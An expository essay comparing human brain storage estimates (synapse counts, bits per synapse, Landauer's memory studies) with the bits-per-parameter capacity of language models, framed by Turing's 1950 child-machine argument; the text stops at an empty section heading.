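# Brain-sized storage, known algorithms and human-level intelligence

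## The three claims in the argument

People have long argued about what a machine would need to match human intelligence. Some say that it must be able to store about as much as a human brain, and that researchers already know the basic methods by which machines can learn, so size is the main thing missing. Others reply that storage is useless unless the machine computes in the right way, and they doubt that anyone knows the right way yet. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) set out nearly all of this argument in the last section of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, a paper much better known for its first section, where he introduced what people now call the Turing test.

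Turing called the test the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a man and a woman, and has to work out which is which while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's place, and the test is whether the interrogator misidentifies the players as often as before.

Turing measured the storage such a machine would need in binary digits, or bits. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, such as the toss of a fair coin, and eight bits make a byte. He cited estimates of the brain's storage that ran from 10^10 to 10^15 bits, or from a little over one gigabyte to 125 terabytes, and leaned towards the low end. He thought that only a very small fraction of this storage served the higher kinds of thinking, and that most of the rest held visual impressions. He would have been surprised if playing the game took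 more than 10^9 bits, half his figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, at least against a blind opponent.

These were guesses, and Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views. His highest estimate for the brain is 100,000 times his lowest, and modern estimates still vary widely. His figure for the game is a tenth of the lowest estimate and a millionth of the highest, so he never claimed that a machine must store as much as a whole brain. He did think a machine would need a lot of storage by the standards of the day, about 6,000 times the 165,000 bits of the Manchester computer he used as his example.

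### Capacity and what fills it

Turing defined a machine's storage capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of states it can be in. A wheel that can stop in three positions has a capacity of log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. A hundred sheets of paper, each with room for 50 lines of 30 decimal digits, can hold 150,000 digits. They can therefore be in any of 10^150,000 states, which gives them a capacity of roughly half a million bits. Combining two machines multiplies their numbers of states, so their capacities add.

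Storage capacity is the most information a system could hold and give back, however much it holds now. The sheets have the same capacity whether they carry a table of logarithms, the digit 7 written 150,000 times, or nothing. Stored information is what the system has learned and can use, and the fair way to measure it is after compression, which removes whatever repeats or follows from the rest. The sheets full of sevens compress to a single short instruction. Stored information can never exceed storage capacity but can be far below it, so a comparison between a brain and a machine goes wrong if it uses one quantity for the brain and the other for the machine.

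Turing was not very worried about building the store. He thought engineers could already manage 10^7 bits, and the parts of a computer that resembled nerve cells ran about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. The problem was "mainly one of programming", and he estimated the labour it would take. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they discarded nothing. That comes to about 1.1 × 10^9 digits, which is the size of the store, so his estimate was for filling the whole store by hand.

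### The child machine

He wanted something quicker. An adult mind, he reasoned, comes from the state of the mind at birth, plus education, plus whatever other experience has happened to it. So why write the adult mind at all? One could write a program for a child's mind and send it to school. Turing supposed that a child's brain is something like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and he hoped that the mechanism would be small enough to program easily. (Whether a newborn's brain really holds so little is still a matter of dispute.)

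Turing did not expect to get the child machine right the first time. An experimenter would build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, which depends on chance mutations, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a cure.

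Turing proposed teaching the machine through rewards and punishments. Whatever it did shortly before a punishment should become less likely to recur, and whatever it did shortly before a reward more likely. He recognized that if the teacher had no other way of communicating, the pupil could receive no more information than the number of rewards and punishments applied. A child who had to discover a poem this way, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. So he also wanted the teacher to be able to give orders in some language. Turing tried out one child machine himself and taught it a few things, though he did not consider the experiment a real success.

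Turing argued that learning leaves a machine's basic rules alone and changes only lesser ones, which hold for a time. He used this distinction to explain how a machine can change its own rules, even though a full set of rules should already cover everything it will ever do. He offered the Constitution of the United States as a parallel. In present-day terms, the basic rules include the learning algorithm, which determines how experience changes what the machine stores, and the lesser rules are the skills the machine learns by following it. The reward rule above fits in a sentence, but the skills it produces might fill the notebook, and the teacher might have very little idea how they work, as Turing expected. People who say that the basic algorithms are known mean the learning rule, so they can also admit that nobody understands how a trained machine translates French into English.

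Turing also assumed, as a first approximation, that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child. This is an assumption about sample efficiency, meaning how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Two learning algorithms can reach the same level of skill but need very different amounts of experience to get there.

A year later, Turing returned to the subject in a radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, broadcast on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May 1951 (Jones, 2004, *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*). He argued that a digital computer can imitate any machine whose behaviour can in principle be calculated, so it can imitate a brain if the brain is a machine of that sort. But the computer needs enough storage and speed to carry out the calculation, and Turing listed both among the assumptions that a critic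 might reasonably challenge. Imitating a more complicated brain would take a larger computer, but the added complexity would all be in the program.

He then compared the programmer to someone on a desert island trying to write a treatise on family life on Mars. The castaway is short of paper, and would not know what to write even with enough of it. Turing regarded the shortage of paper as a technical or financial problem and the ignorance as a more fundamental one. He fully agreed with critics who said that nobody yet knew how to program a computer to behave like a brain.

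Half a century later, Stephen Wolfram restated the case for storage in *A New Kind of Science* (2002). He strongly suspected that a key element of human-like thinking is a store of experiences comparable to a person's. He thought computers were beginning to have about as much storage as a brain, and he expected that algorithms on ordinary machines could eventually handle the rest of human-like thinking. But he attributed the failures of the machines of his day more to method than to storage.

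### Synapses and parameters

Today's argument is mostly about two kinds of storage. The brain's consists of neurons, or nerve cells, and synapses, which are connections between neurons whose strength can change with learning. According to a note on human memory in Wolfram's book, people have suspected since the early 1900s that long-term memory is somehow stored in those strengths. This is why the number of synapses matters so much in estimating how much a brain can store.

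The machine's notebook is an artificial neural network, a program built from many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers, adds up the products and passes on a result. The adjustable numbers are called parameters, or weights, and training sets their values. The architecture is the network's fixed plan, which specifies how the units connect and what each one computes. In Turing's picture, the parameters are the blank sheets, and the architecture and learning algorithm are the mechanism. Parameters look much like synapses, but how many bits a parameter or a synapse holds has to be measured. Until then, counting synapses and parameters cannot show how a brain's storage compares with a network's.

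### The claims, and what follows from them

People on both sides tend to conflate three claims. The storage claim is that a machine needs about as much storage as a brain to reach human-level intelligence. The computation claim is that storage is useless unless the machine computes in the right way. The known-algorithms claim is that researchers already have the core algorithms. Its defenders use "core algorithms" to mean a few general methods of learning and search (trying many possible answers and comparing them) from which training can produce the rest of intelligence.

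The computation claim often appears as a rebuttal of the storage claim, but it doesn't show that the storage is unnecessary. Storage could be useless without enough computation and still be required, just as bread requires flour even though flour is useless without an oven. Large brains or networks that fail therefore show only that storage is not sufficient. Testing whether it is necessary requires looking at what small brains and small networks can do.

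The computation claim on its own is also almost undeniable. Nobody thinks that a disk with as much storage as a brain is intelligent if it is full of random digits. The claim becomes significant when someone adds that the right way of computing is still unknown.

If the storage claim and the known-algorithms claim are both true, size is the main obstacle, and scaling will close most of the gap to human-level intelligence. (Scaling means improving a system by adding parameters, data or computation while keeping the method much the same.) One could then track progress fairly well by the size of the machines. Storage alone would still not be enough, since something has to fill it. *"Not Enough Stuff" Arguments in AI*, an undated page on the Humphrys Computing website, lists things that people have blamed for the shortcomings of AI: too little speed, too few neurons or too little memory, too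 little data, and too little time to learn. It concludes that these complaints have largely proved right.

Suppose instead that the computation claim is true and the known-algorithms claim is false. Size is then a poor guide to progress, because a machine could have more storage than the brain and still be far from human-level intelligence. If the storage claim is also true, machines with less storage than the brain cannot reach human-level intelligence, and machines with more may or may not. John McCarthy (2007), a computer scientist at Stanford, took roughly this position in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, but without the minimum storage requirement. He wrote that programs had plenty of speed and memory, and that in his opinion the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He reported that most AI researchers believed the field needed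 new fundamental ideas, and he concluded that no one could predict when human-level intelligence would arrive.

In a less discussed case, the algorithms are known but the storage claim is false. A machine much smaller than a brain could then reach human-level intelligence. If large networks still fell short, insufficient size would not explain it. The cause would have to be their data or training, or the algorithms would not be the right ones after all.

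### What counts as human-level

The storage claim is that a machine needs a certain size to be human-level. The claim depends heavily on what "human-level" means, and authors mean different things by it.

Machines may already have reached human-level intelligence by Turing's standard, which is success in the imitation game. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of correctly identifying a computer with 10^9 bits of storage after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a forecast, not the pass mark. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran five-minute games in which each interrogator talked to a person and a machine at once. Interrogators picked the language model GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of games when it was instructed to play a young, introverted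 person who used slang, but in only 36 per cent when it had minimal instructions. Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, tested an older model, GPT-4, without a time limit, and only one participant mistook it for a person. Whether a machine passes therefore depends on the length of the game and the instructions it receives, and probably on the model too.

The result is only weak evidence about Turing's storage figure. Another model in the Jones and Bergen experiment, LLaMa-3.1-405B, did about as well as the people it played against. Its 405 billion parameters, even at one bit each, would take up about 400 times Turing's 10^9 bits. But a much smaller network might have done as well, so his figure could still be right.

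*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a common name for the goal.) It requires a machine to match a well-educated adult across ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, knowledge and memory. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent. Both got zero for "long-term memory storage", which here means the ability to keep acquiring and retaining new information from recent experience. This is close to what other researchers call continual learning, which means learning new things during use, lastingly and without losing what one learned before. The score does not measure storage capacity, so a network with room for a great deal of information could still get zero.

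Other papers use different standards. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) compares systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) favours measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks, a standard that a vast store of facts does not meet by itself. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects "human-level intelligence" as a definition because people differ too much from one another to serve as a fixed standard and are not fully general themselves.

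That last complaint is fair if one wants a theorem, but an argument about storage can use a rougher standard, the ability to learn and do the range of intellectual work that people do. This standard is much harder to meet than five minutes of typed conversation. Turing had something like it in mind when he hoped that machines would eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields". He gave no storage figure for that hope, since his 10^9 bits referred to the imitation game.

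## How much the human brain stores

Since Turing's day, researchers have estimated the brain's storage in two ways. Some multiply the number of synapses by the number of bits each can hold, which gives about 7 × 10^14 bits. Others test what people remember and calculate how much information they must have kept, which gives about 10^9 bits. These estimates are further apart than the lowest and highest figures Turing cited. Much of the gap, though perhaps not all of it, arises because the first method estimates how much the brain can store and the second estimates how much it has stored.

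### Counting synapses

The human brain has about 10^11 neurons, but most are small cells in the cerebellum with only a handful of synapses each. The neocortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception, language and planning, has about 20 billion neurons. These average about 7,000 synapses each, for a total of 1.4 × 10^14. AI Impacts, a group that studies the prospects of AI, gives this figure in *Scale of the Human Brain*, along with textbook estimates for the cortex that range from 0.6 to 2.4 × 10^14, including one of 1.5 × 10^14 from anatomical studies around the turn of the century.

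AI Impacts had no convincing measurements of synapse density outside the neocortex, so it extrapolated from the neocortex's share of the brain's volume (about 80 per cent) and energy use (about 44 per cent). The whole brain has about 1.3 times as many synapses as the neocortex if their number is proportional to volume, and about 2.3 times as many if it is proportional to energy use. These assumptions give a total of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses. Popular accounts sometimes give 7 × 10^14 or more, apparently by multiplying the cortical average of 7,000 synapses per neuron by the number of neurons in the whole brain, including those with only a handful of synapses.

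The number of synapses in the cortex is uncertain by a factor of about four, which is small for this subject.

### How many bits a synapse holds

As with Turing's wheel, a synapse's capacity depends on how many states it can reliably be in, so one with 16 possible strengths holds four bits. Strength varies continuously, so precision limits the number of states. If learning can only set a strength to within a factor of two, strengths that differ by ten per cent count as the same state.

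Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, measured this precision by comparing naturally occurring pairs of synapses with the same history. An axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output, sometimes makes two synapses on the same dendrite, one of the branches on which a neuron receives its input. Both synapses have then had the same signals from the axon and the same activity in the dendrite. If experience sets the strength of a synapse precisely, the two should be equally strong, and any difference between them shows how imprecise the process is.

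The team used electron microscope images to reconstruct a block of rat hippocampus, a brain region that helps form new memories. The block measured 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres and contained 449 synapses. Most were on spines, small knobs on the dendrite. The volume of a spine's head is a good guide to the strength of its synapse. The team found ten suitable pairs in the block and seven more in tissue from two other rats.

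The heads in each pair were almost the same size. In a typical pair, the standard deviation was 8.3 per cent of the mean, and small heads matched as closely as large ones. The researchers calculated that 17 random pairs would match this well only about once in 5,000 tries. Spines that shared an axon but sat on different dendrites were no more alike than spines chosen at random.

The largest head had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. The team counted two neighbouring sizes as distinguishable if an ideal observer could assign a head to the right one 69 per cent of the time, a common threshold in research on perception. With a spread of 8.3 per cent, each size has to be about 17 per cent larger than the one below it. A sixty-fold range contains ln 60 / ln 1.17, or about 26, such steps, and log₂ 26 is about 4.7 bits.

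The choice of threshold matters little, since a threshold of 76 per cent gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits. The small sample is a bigger problem, because seventeen pairs from one part of the rat hippocampus are weak evidence for a number that people multiply by 150 trillion human synapses.

Three of the same researchers and a colleague later reanalysed the data in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024). They pointed out that the older method spreads its sizes evenly over the whole range, including gaps where no spine head falls, so it tends to count too many sizes. It is also very sensitive to extreme values. When they added a single large spine head from an earlier study, the older method gave 39 sizes.

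The new method starts from the ten pairs in the original block, which have a typical spread of 12 per cent. It sorts all 288 complete spine heads in the block by volume and groups them into bins, so that no two heads in a bin differ by more than that spread. This gave 24 bins, and adding the large head raised the number only to 25. If every size were equally common, a synapse would hold log₂ 24, or 4.59 bits. Some sizes are more common than others, which lowers the average to 4.1 bits.

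The re-estimate therefore confirms the original figure fairly closely, at least for this block of tissue. Other tissue may differ. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation* (Samavat et al., 2022) examined another layer of the hippocampus after long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of synapses that experimenters produce by stimulating them. Even then, the spine heads fell into only ten sizes, or about 3 bits. None of these measurements comes from human cortex.

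### From one synapse to the whole cortex

If the cortex has 1.5 × 10^14 synapses and each stores 4.7 bits, the total is about 7 × 10^14 bits, or 88 terabytes. At 4.1 bits per synapse the total is 77 terabytes, and at 3 bits it is 56. At 4.7 bits, the lowest and highest textbook counts of cortical synapses give 35 and 141 terabytes, and the AI Impacts range of synapse counts for the whole brain gives roughly 106 to 188. All of these estimates are within a factor of three of 88 terabytes.

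Terrence Sejnowski, one of the senior researchers behind the 2015 measurement, publicly gave a larger figure for the brain's capacity, "at least a petabyte, in the same ballpark as the World Wide Web", according to PsyPost's *Memory capacity of brain is 10 times more than previously thought*. A petabyte is 8 × 10^15 bits. Storing that much at 4.7 bits per synapse would take about 1.7 × 10^15 synapses, more than five times the highest AI Impacts figure for the whole brain. The measurement doesn't support a petabyte unless the brain has far more synapses than these counts suggest or stores a great deal in some other way.

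The brain might well store some information in another way. The sum counts only how strong each synapse is and leaves out which neurons it connects. Synapses grow and disappear, so experience can also change the wiring, and the pattern of connections can hold information. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia*, a theoretical paper, gives a simple upper bound. It treats the growth of a new synapse as a choice among possible targets, so the choice can hold at most the base-two logarithm of the number of targets, in bits.

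If a growing synapse could connect to any of 1,000 neurons, the choice of neuron would store about 10 bits, twice as much as the synapse's strength does, and the total for the cortex would rise to about 275 terabytes. If it could connect to any of the 20 billion neurons in the neocortex, the choice would store 34 bits. But an axon passes close to only a tiny fraction of those neurons, so the real figure must be much lower.

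Neurons may also store information outside their synapses, but nobody has a good estimate of how much. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether some learned information is stored in gene expression (which genes a cell has switched on) or elsewhere in the cell. Samavat and colleagues' method is based only on the size of spine heads, and they note that biochemical and structural changes could add to their estimate.

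*Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* analyses a model memory network and finds that groups of synapses can interact, so that together they carry more information about the stored data than they do separately. Adding up the information from each synapse alone would therefore underestimate the total stored. But these interactions can't raise the capacity of the synapses' strengths above 88 terabytes, because that figure already counts every possible combination of strengths.

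### Why the usable amount may be much smaller

When a signal arrives, a synapse often fails to release any of the chemical that would pass it on, so a single signal gives little information about how strong the synapse is. Bartol and colleagues calculated that a synapse that responds to one signal in ten would need to average over about 1,300 signals to achieve the precision they measured, which takes 22 minutes at one signal a second. They proposed that synapses set their size by averaging their history over minutes. Synapse strengths may therefore be precise even though the brain cannot read any one of them quickly. A neuron does combine signals from thousands of synapses at once, which reduces the noise, but the result then depends on many synapses together.

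Synapses can also duplicate one another's information. In the rat hippocampus pairs, for example, two synapses that always end up the same size hold hardly more information than one. The measurement of how much a synapse can hold depends on finding such pairs. They were a small minority of the spines in the block, but neurons could duplicate information in less visible ways.

Some synapses are innate, so their information comes from the genome rather than from experience. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, guesses that leaving out innate synapses in the cortex would reduce the total by less than half.

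Models of memory suggest a larger reduction. Researchers store patterns of activity in the synapses of a simple network, give the network a cue, and test how well it recalls the original pattern. *Structural Plasticity, Effectual Connectivity, and Memory in Cortex* defines capacity as the information the recalled patterns carry about the originals, divided by the number of synapses. An ideal observer could recover more information by inspecting every synapse, but the brain has no such observer.

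The Hopfield network is the best-known model of this kind. A network of N neurons, each connected to all the others, has about N² synapses and can recall about 0.14N random patterns, each N bits long. It can therefore return about 0.14N² bits, or 0.14 bits per synapse, even though its synapses can have many different strengths. The Willshaw model has synapses that are only on or off and stores patterns in which few neurons are active. It can return up to ln 2 (about 0.69) bits per synapse when the network is extremely large. Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel (2014), in *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses*, calculated corrections for networks of finite size and found that realistic networks fall well short of such limits.

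At 0.14 bits per synapse, the cortex could retrieve about 2.6 terabytes, and at 0.69 bits, about 13 terabytes. These figures come from networks that memorize random patterns, which the cortex probably doesn't spend much time doing, so they are more a reason for caution about the 88-terabyte figure than a replacement for it. That figure counts only what the synapses could hold, not how much of it the brain could retrieve.

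When a synapse has only a few possible strengths, new memories automatically overwrite old ones. Barrett and van Rossum (2008) calculated in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* that a network of such synapses can still store about as much as one whose synapses have no limits on their strength, as long as each neuron has fewer than a certain number of synapses. That number is comparable to the number in real brains.

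### What people remember

A different approach is to estimate storage from what people have learned, rather than from synapses. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research estimated in several ways how much information a normal adult retains from experience. His results were around 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes. He was only trying to get the order of magnitude right.

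One way was to measure how fast people put information into long-term memory. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes the experiments, some by Landauer and some by others. People read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, sentences, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. Minutes or days later they took a test, often with true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, so that even a vague memory could help. In many of the experiments, other people took the same test without having seen the material, and the difference in scores showed how much came from memory rather than sensible guessing. Landauer converted the difference into bits and divided by the time spent studying. The result was close to two bits a second for every kind of material.

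Remembering a picture could take surprisingly few bits. In an experiment from the 1970s, people looked at 10,000 scenes for a few seconds each, and could later pick the familiar scene out of a pair 83 per cent of the time. Suppose that memory assigns each scene a random code of fixed length, and that people recognize a scene by finding its code in memory. They have to guess only when the new scene has the same code as one of the 10,000 old ones, and half of those guesses are right. An accuracy of 83 per cent therefore means that they guess on 34 per cent of the pairs. That would happen with about 24,000 possible codes, which take between 14 and 15 bits each. If each scene was on view for five seconds, that is about three bits a second, close to Landauer's rate.

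This is the least information that could produce the score, and the test was easy. Telling a wedding from a beach takes much less information than telling one wedding from another. If people also remember details they weren't tested on, they have stored more than the experiment shows.

At two bits a second for sixteen hours a day, a person would take in about 2.9 × 10^9 bits in seventy years. But people also forget, and Landauer used measured rates of loss as well as rates of input. If someone gains r bits a year and loses a fraction f of the store each year, then after t years the store holds

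(r / f) × (1 − e^(−ft)) bits.

Two bits a second comes to about 42 million bits a year. If 2 per cent of the store were lost each year, a rate chosen only for illustration, it could never exceed about 2.1 × 10^9 bits and would hold about 1.6 × 10^9 after seventy years. Forgetting at this rate makes little difference to the order of magnitude.

Landauer also worked from what people evidently know. He used a dictionary study to estimate how many words Stanford students knew, and calculated that a code for the sounds of a word takes about 30 to 50 bits. At 50 bits each, the sounds of 50,000 words take only 2.5 million bits. Most of what an adult knows is the meanings of the words and everything else. Still, his estimates from knowledge and performance were of the same order of magnitude as his estimates from learning rates.

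The best thing about Landauer's figure is that different methods agree on it, but most of those methods are limited to what experimenters can easily test. Merkle notes that Landauer did not measure how many bits per second people learn while learning to ride a bicycle. Skills like this, and the trained perception that goes with them, might take up much more storage than facts do.

The estimate drew a published response, *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988). Landauer replied in the same journal with *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). The distinction in his title is fair, because nothing in the experiments shows that anyone's memory was full. A person who learns at two bits a second for seventy years ends up with about 10^9 bits whether the brain has room for twice as much or a million times as much. Landauer's figure is therefore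 an estimate of stored information, and it sets a minimum for storage capacity.

### One language, and a lifetime at ten bits a second

Knowledge of a language is easier to itemize than a whole memory. A speaker who knows 40,000 words needs about 10 bits a word, or 400,000 bits altogether, to tell their sound patterns apart, and another 80,000 bits to know roughly how common each word is. The language's individual speech sounds take about 750 bits, and its grammar only about 700. Word meanings take far more, at perhaps 300 bits a word, or 12 million bits. The total is about 12.5 million bits, or 1.5 megabytes.

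The figure for meanings is by far the least certain, and the true value could plausibly be a twentieth as large or three times as large. Even so, a whole language would take up only a few per cent of Landauer's 10^9 bits. So his total isn't absurdly small if most of what people know is about as compact as a language.

The speed at which people act suggests a rough ceiling on how much the brain stores. A very good typist copying a manuscript types about 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, so each character carries about one bit, less than it would if the typist chose freely among all the keys. The typist therefore produces about ten bits a second. Many other human activities have similar rates.

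If everything a person learned had to pass through a channel of this size, they could take in at most 1.7 × 10^10 bits, or 2.1 gigabytes, in eighty years at sixteen hours a day. Landauer's two bits a second would then mean that people keep about a fifth of what they take in, which seems, if anything, too high.

But the ceiling depends on that assumption. Ten bits a second describes people's behavior, and their eyes and ears take in far more. Some of that input could shape the brain without affecting what a person does at the time. For example, a child watching leaves move in the wind may learn something about motion that a typing test wouldn't detect.

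### Byrnes and the man who memorized books

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, arrived at a higher figure by comparing people with a language model. He guessed that at least a tenth of the cortex mainly holds what such models also learn, such as grammar, vocabulary and general knowledge. He estimated that GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters, could be compressed to 100 gigabytes without losing much. He also guessed that it contained a hundred times as much of this material as any person's brain, which would mean a person stores about one gigabyte of it. If that takes up at least a tenth of the cortex, the whole cortex holds at most about ten gigabytes, which he proposed as an upper limit for an adult brain.

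As a check, he calculated that permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years would take ten gigabytes. He thought this rate was, if anything, too high, and it is fifty times Landauer's. He doubted that the rest of the cortex must hold far more for vision, hearing and movement, because researchers have trained networks that do each of these things at least decently, and he believed that all of these networks would compress to less than a gigabyte.

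Several steps here are guesses, as Byrnes admits. The comparison also requires knowing how much information GPT-3's parameters hold, which researchers can measure much better now than when he wrote. A reader of the post objected that Byrnes had assumed the hardest part, that a language model from 2022 already stores everything human language ability requires. If people know something about language that the model doesn't, their share could be much larger than a hundredth.

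In a June 2024 correction, Byrnes raised his limit from ten gigabytes to 100 because he no longer felt safe with the lower figure. Another reader had reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as the American Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorized 9,000 or even 12,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that this much English might take about three gigabytes if Peek stored it efficiently. That fits within ten gigabytes, but Peek also memorized phone books, which are harder to compress, and nobody knows whether he stored words or something more like pictures of the pages.

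Peek's case conflicts more with Landauer's figure than with Byrnes's. Suppose a book has 500,000 characters and each takes only one bit, which is about as far as English compresses. Nine thousand books would then take 4.5 × 10^9 bits, several times Landauer's estimate for everything an adult remembers. The stories about Peek are not controlled measurements, and Landauer was describing ordinary adults. But if the stories are even roughly true, a human brain can hold several times more than most people ever store.

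### The size of the gap

The estimates fall over a range of nearly eight orders of magnitude, an order of magnitude being a factor of ten.

| Estimate | Bits | Bytes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical synapses at 4.7 bits each | 7 × 10^14 | 88 terabytes | How many combinations of strengths the synapses can have |
| Cortical synapses at 0.14 bits each | 2 × 10^13 | 2.6 terabytes | What they could return if the cortex worked like a Hopfield network |
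| Byrnes, after his correction | 8 × 10^11 | 100 gigabytes | An upper limit on stored information that allows for exceptional memories |
| Byrnes, before his correction | 8 × 10^10 | 10 gigabytes | An upper limit on stored information, based on a language model |
| Ten bits a second for eighty years | 1.7 × 10^10 | 2.1 gigabytes | What could enter memory at the speed at which people act |
| Landauer | 10^9 | 125 megabytes | What an ordinary adult retains, judging by tests of memory and knowledge |
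| One language | 1.2 × 10^7 | 1.5 megabytes | What a speaker has to know about words, sounds and grammar |

The 88 terabytes is about 700,000 times Landauer's figure and about 900 times Byrnes's corrected limit of 100 gigabytes. Choosing the estimates to make the gap small reduces it to a factor of 26, between what a cortex-sized Hopfield network could return and Byrnes's limit. But this compares a pessimistic model of the hardware with a deliberately generous limit on what people know, so the true gap is probably larger. If so, an adult's brain has room for hundreds or thousands of times more than the adult has learned.

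Landauer suggested that people can recall facts flexibly and creatively because they have so much more hardware than the facts require. A tightly compressed file is awkward to search, and a program usually has to unpack it first. People can reach the same memory from a smell, a rhyme or half a name, and a brain that filed the memory under all of these would use far more synapses than it needs to store the memory alone.

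Byrnes's related explanation is that a synapse does calculations as well as storing information, so a fact used in a thousand different calculations may need a thousand synapses. He adds that the visual cortex probably has to learn the same skills, such as detecting edges, separately for every part of the field of view. He also came to think that spare capacity helps a brain learn.

Landauer called his idea speculation, and the gap it has to explain is large. If an adult retains 10^9 bits, the cortex has about 150,000 synapses per bit.

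## How much a trained network stores, and how that compares with a brain

Language models store two or more bits of information per parameter, which seems to be much denser than storage in the cortex. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Researchers measure how much it can store by training it on data whose exact information content they know, and increasing the amount of data until the model can't store any more.

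### Filling a network with random text

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured memorization using random tokens, because a model can predict much of ordinary text from grammar and general knowledge without having memorized it. A token is the unit in which a model reads text, usually a word or part of one. They drew each token from a list of 2,048, all equally likely, so each token carried log₂ 2,048, or 11 bits, and a sequence of 64 carried 704 bits. Earlier tokens didn't help predict later ones, so a model could predict a sequence only by memorizing it.

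Morris and colleagues then used the model's predictions to calculate how much it had memorized. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of p, a standard compression method needs about −log₂ p bits to record that token. An untrained model gives every token about the same probability, so each one takes 11 bits. If training raises the probability of the correct token to one half, recording it takes only one bit, and the other ten must be stored in the model. They added up the bits saved over each dataset.

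The models memorized small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the amount each model memorized rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, or some 36,000 sequences. This limit grew almost in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter, though individual models ranged from 2.9 to 3.9. These figures are minimum estimates of capacity, because training does not always find the best parameter values.

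Each parameter in these models was a 16-bit number, so by Turing's definition it had a capacity of 16 bits, but training used fewer than four. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average amount stored only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Storage therefore depends much more on the number of parameters than on their precision.

Real text has patterns, and what a model learns from it changes when its storage is full. Morris and colleagues trained models on short passages from the web, with duplicates removed. As the amount of text approached a model's capacity, the model got worse at predicting passages it had not seen. Once the text exceeded capacity, those predictions improved quickly. Researchers call this fall and recovery double descent. One explanation is that a model without room to store each passage separately has to store what the passages have in common. With enough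 text, the models could complete passages from their training data hardly more often than new passages.

Commercial models train far beyond this point. Morris and colleagues give the example of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about one bit per 500 tokens, so it can't have memorized more than a tiny fraction of its training data.

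### Invented biographies

Reciting random tokens is very different from knowing something. In an earlier experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can learn. They invented up to 20 million people and picked each one's birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer at random from lists. They then trained models on descriptions of these people written in ordinary English.

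The lengths of the lists determine how much there is to learn. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, so a date carries 16 bits, and one person's facts carry about 48 bits, plus a few for the name. The facts about twenty million people come to about 10^9 bits, which happens to be Landauer's estimate for everything an adult remembers.

Allen-Zhu and Li used a model's accuracy to calculate the least information it must have stored. With enough training, this came to about two bits per parameter for models of many sizes and designs. After some further training, the models could use what they had learned to answer questions about a person or compare two people's birthdays. The two-bit figure therefore describes usable knowledge, which makes it more comparable than the 3.6-bit figure to what Landauer measured in people.

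The models stored two bits per parameter only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times during training. With 100 appearances, they stored one bit per parameter. When the training data contained seven times as much junk as useful text, the amount of useful knowledge stored fell by a factor of 20 if each useful fact appeared 100 times, and by a factor of 1.3 if it appeared 1,000 times. Putting a special marker at the start of each useful passage reduced the loss at 100 appearances from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

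Engineers often shrink a finished model by rounding its parameters to fewer digits, a process called quantization. Rounding from 16 bits to 8 lost none of the knowledge, but rounding to 4 bits left only 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. At 8 bits, knowledge takes up a quarter of the space, or 2 bits per parameter, which is dense for a system that nobody designed for storage.

The experiment also covered mixture-of-experts models, which have many groups of parameters, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. One with 32 experts used 8.8 per cent of its parameters at a time, yet an ordinary model of the same total size stored only 1.3 times as much. Experts can evidently hold facts while idle, so storage depends mainly on the total number of parameters.

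At two bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. GPT-3 could hold 44 to 79 gigabytes at 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter. Byrnes had guessed 100 gigabytes, so this step of his argument about the brain was roughly right.

### Inferring size from facts

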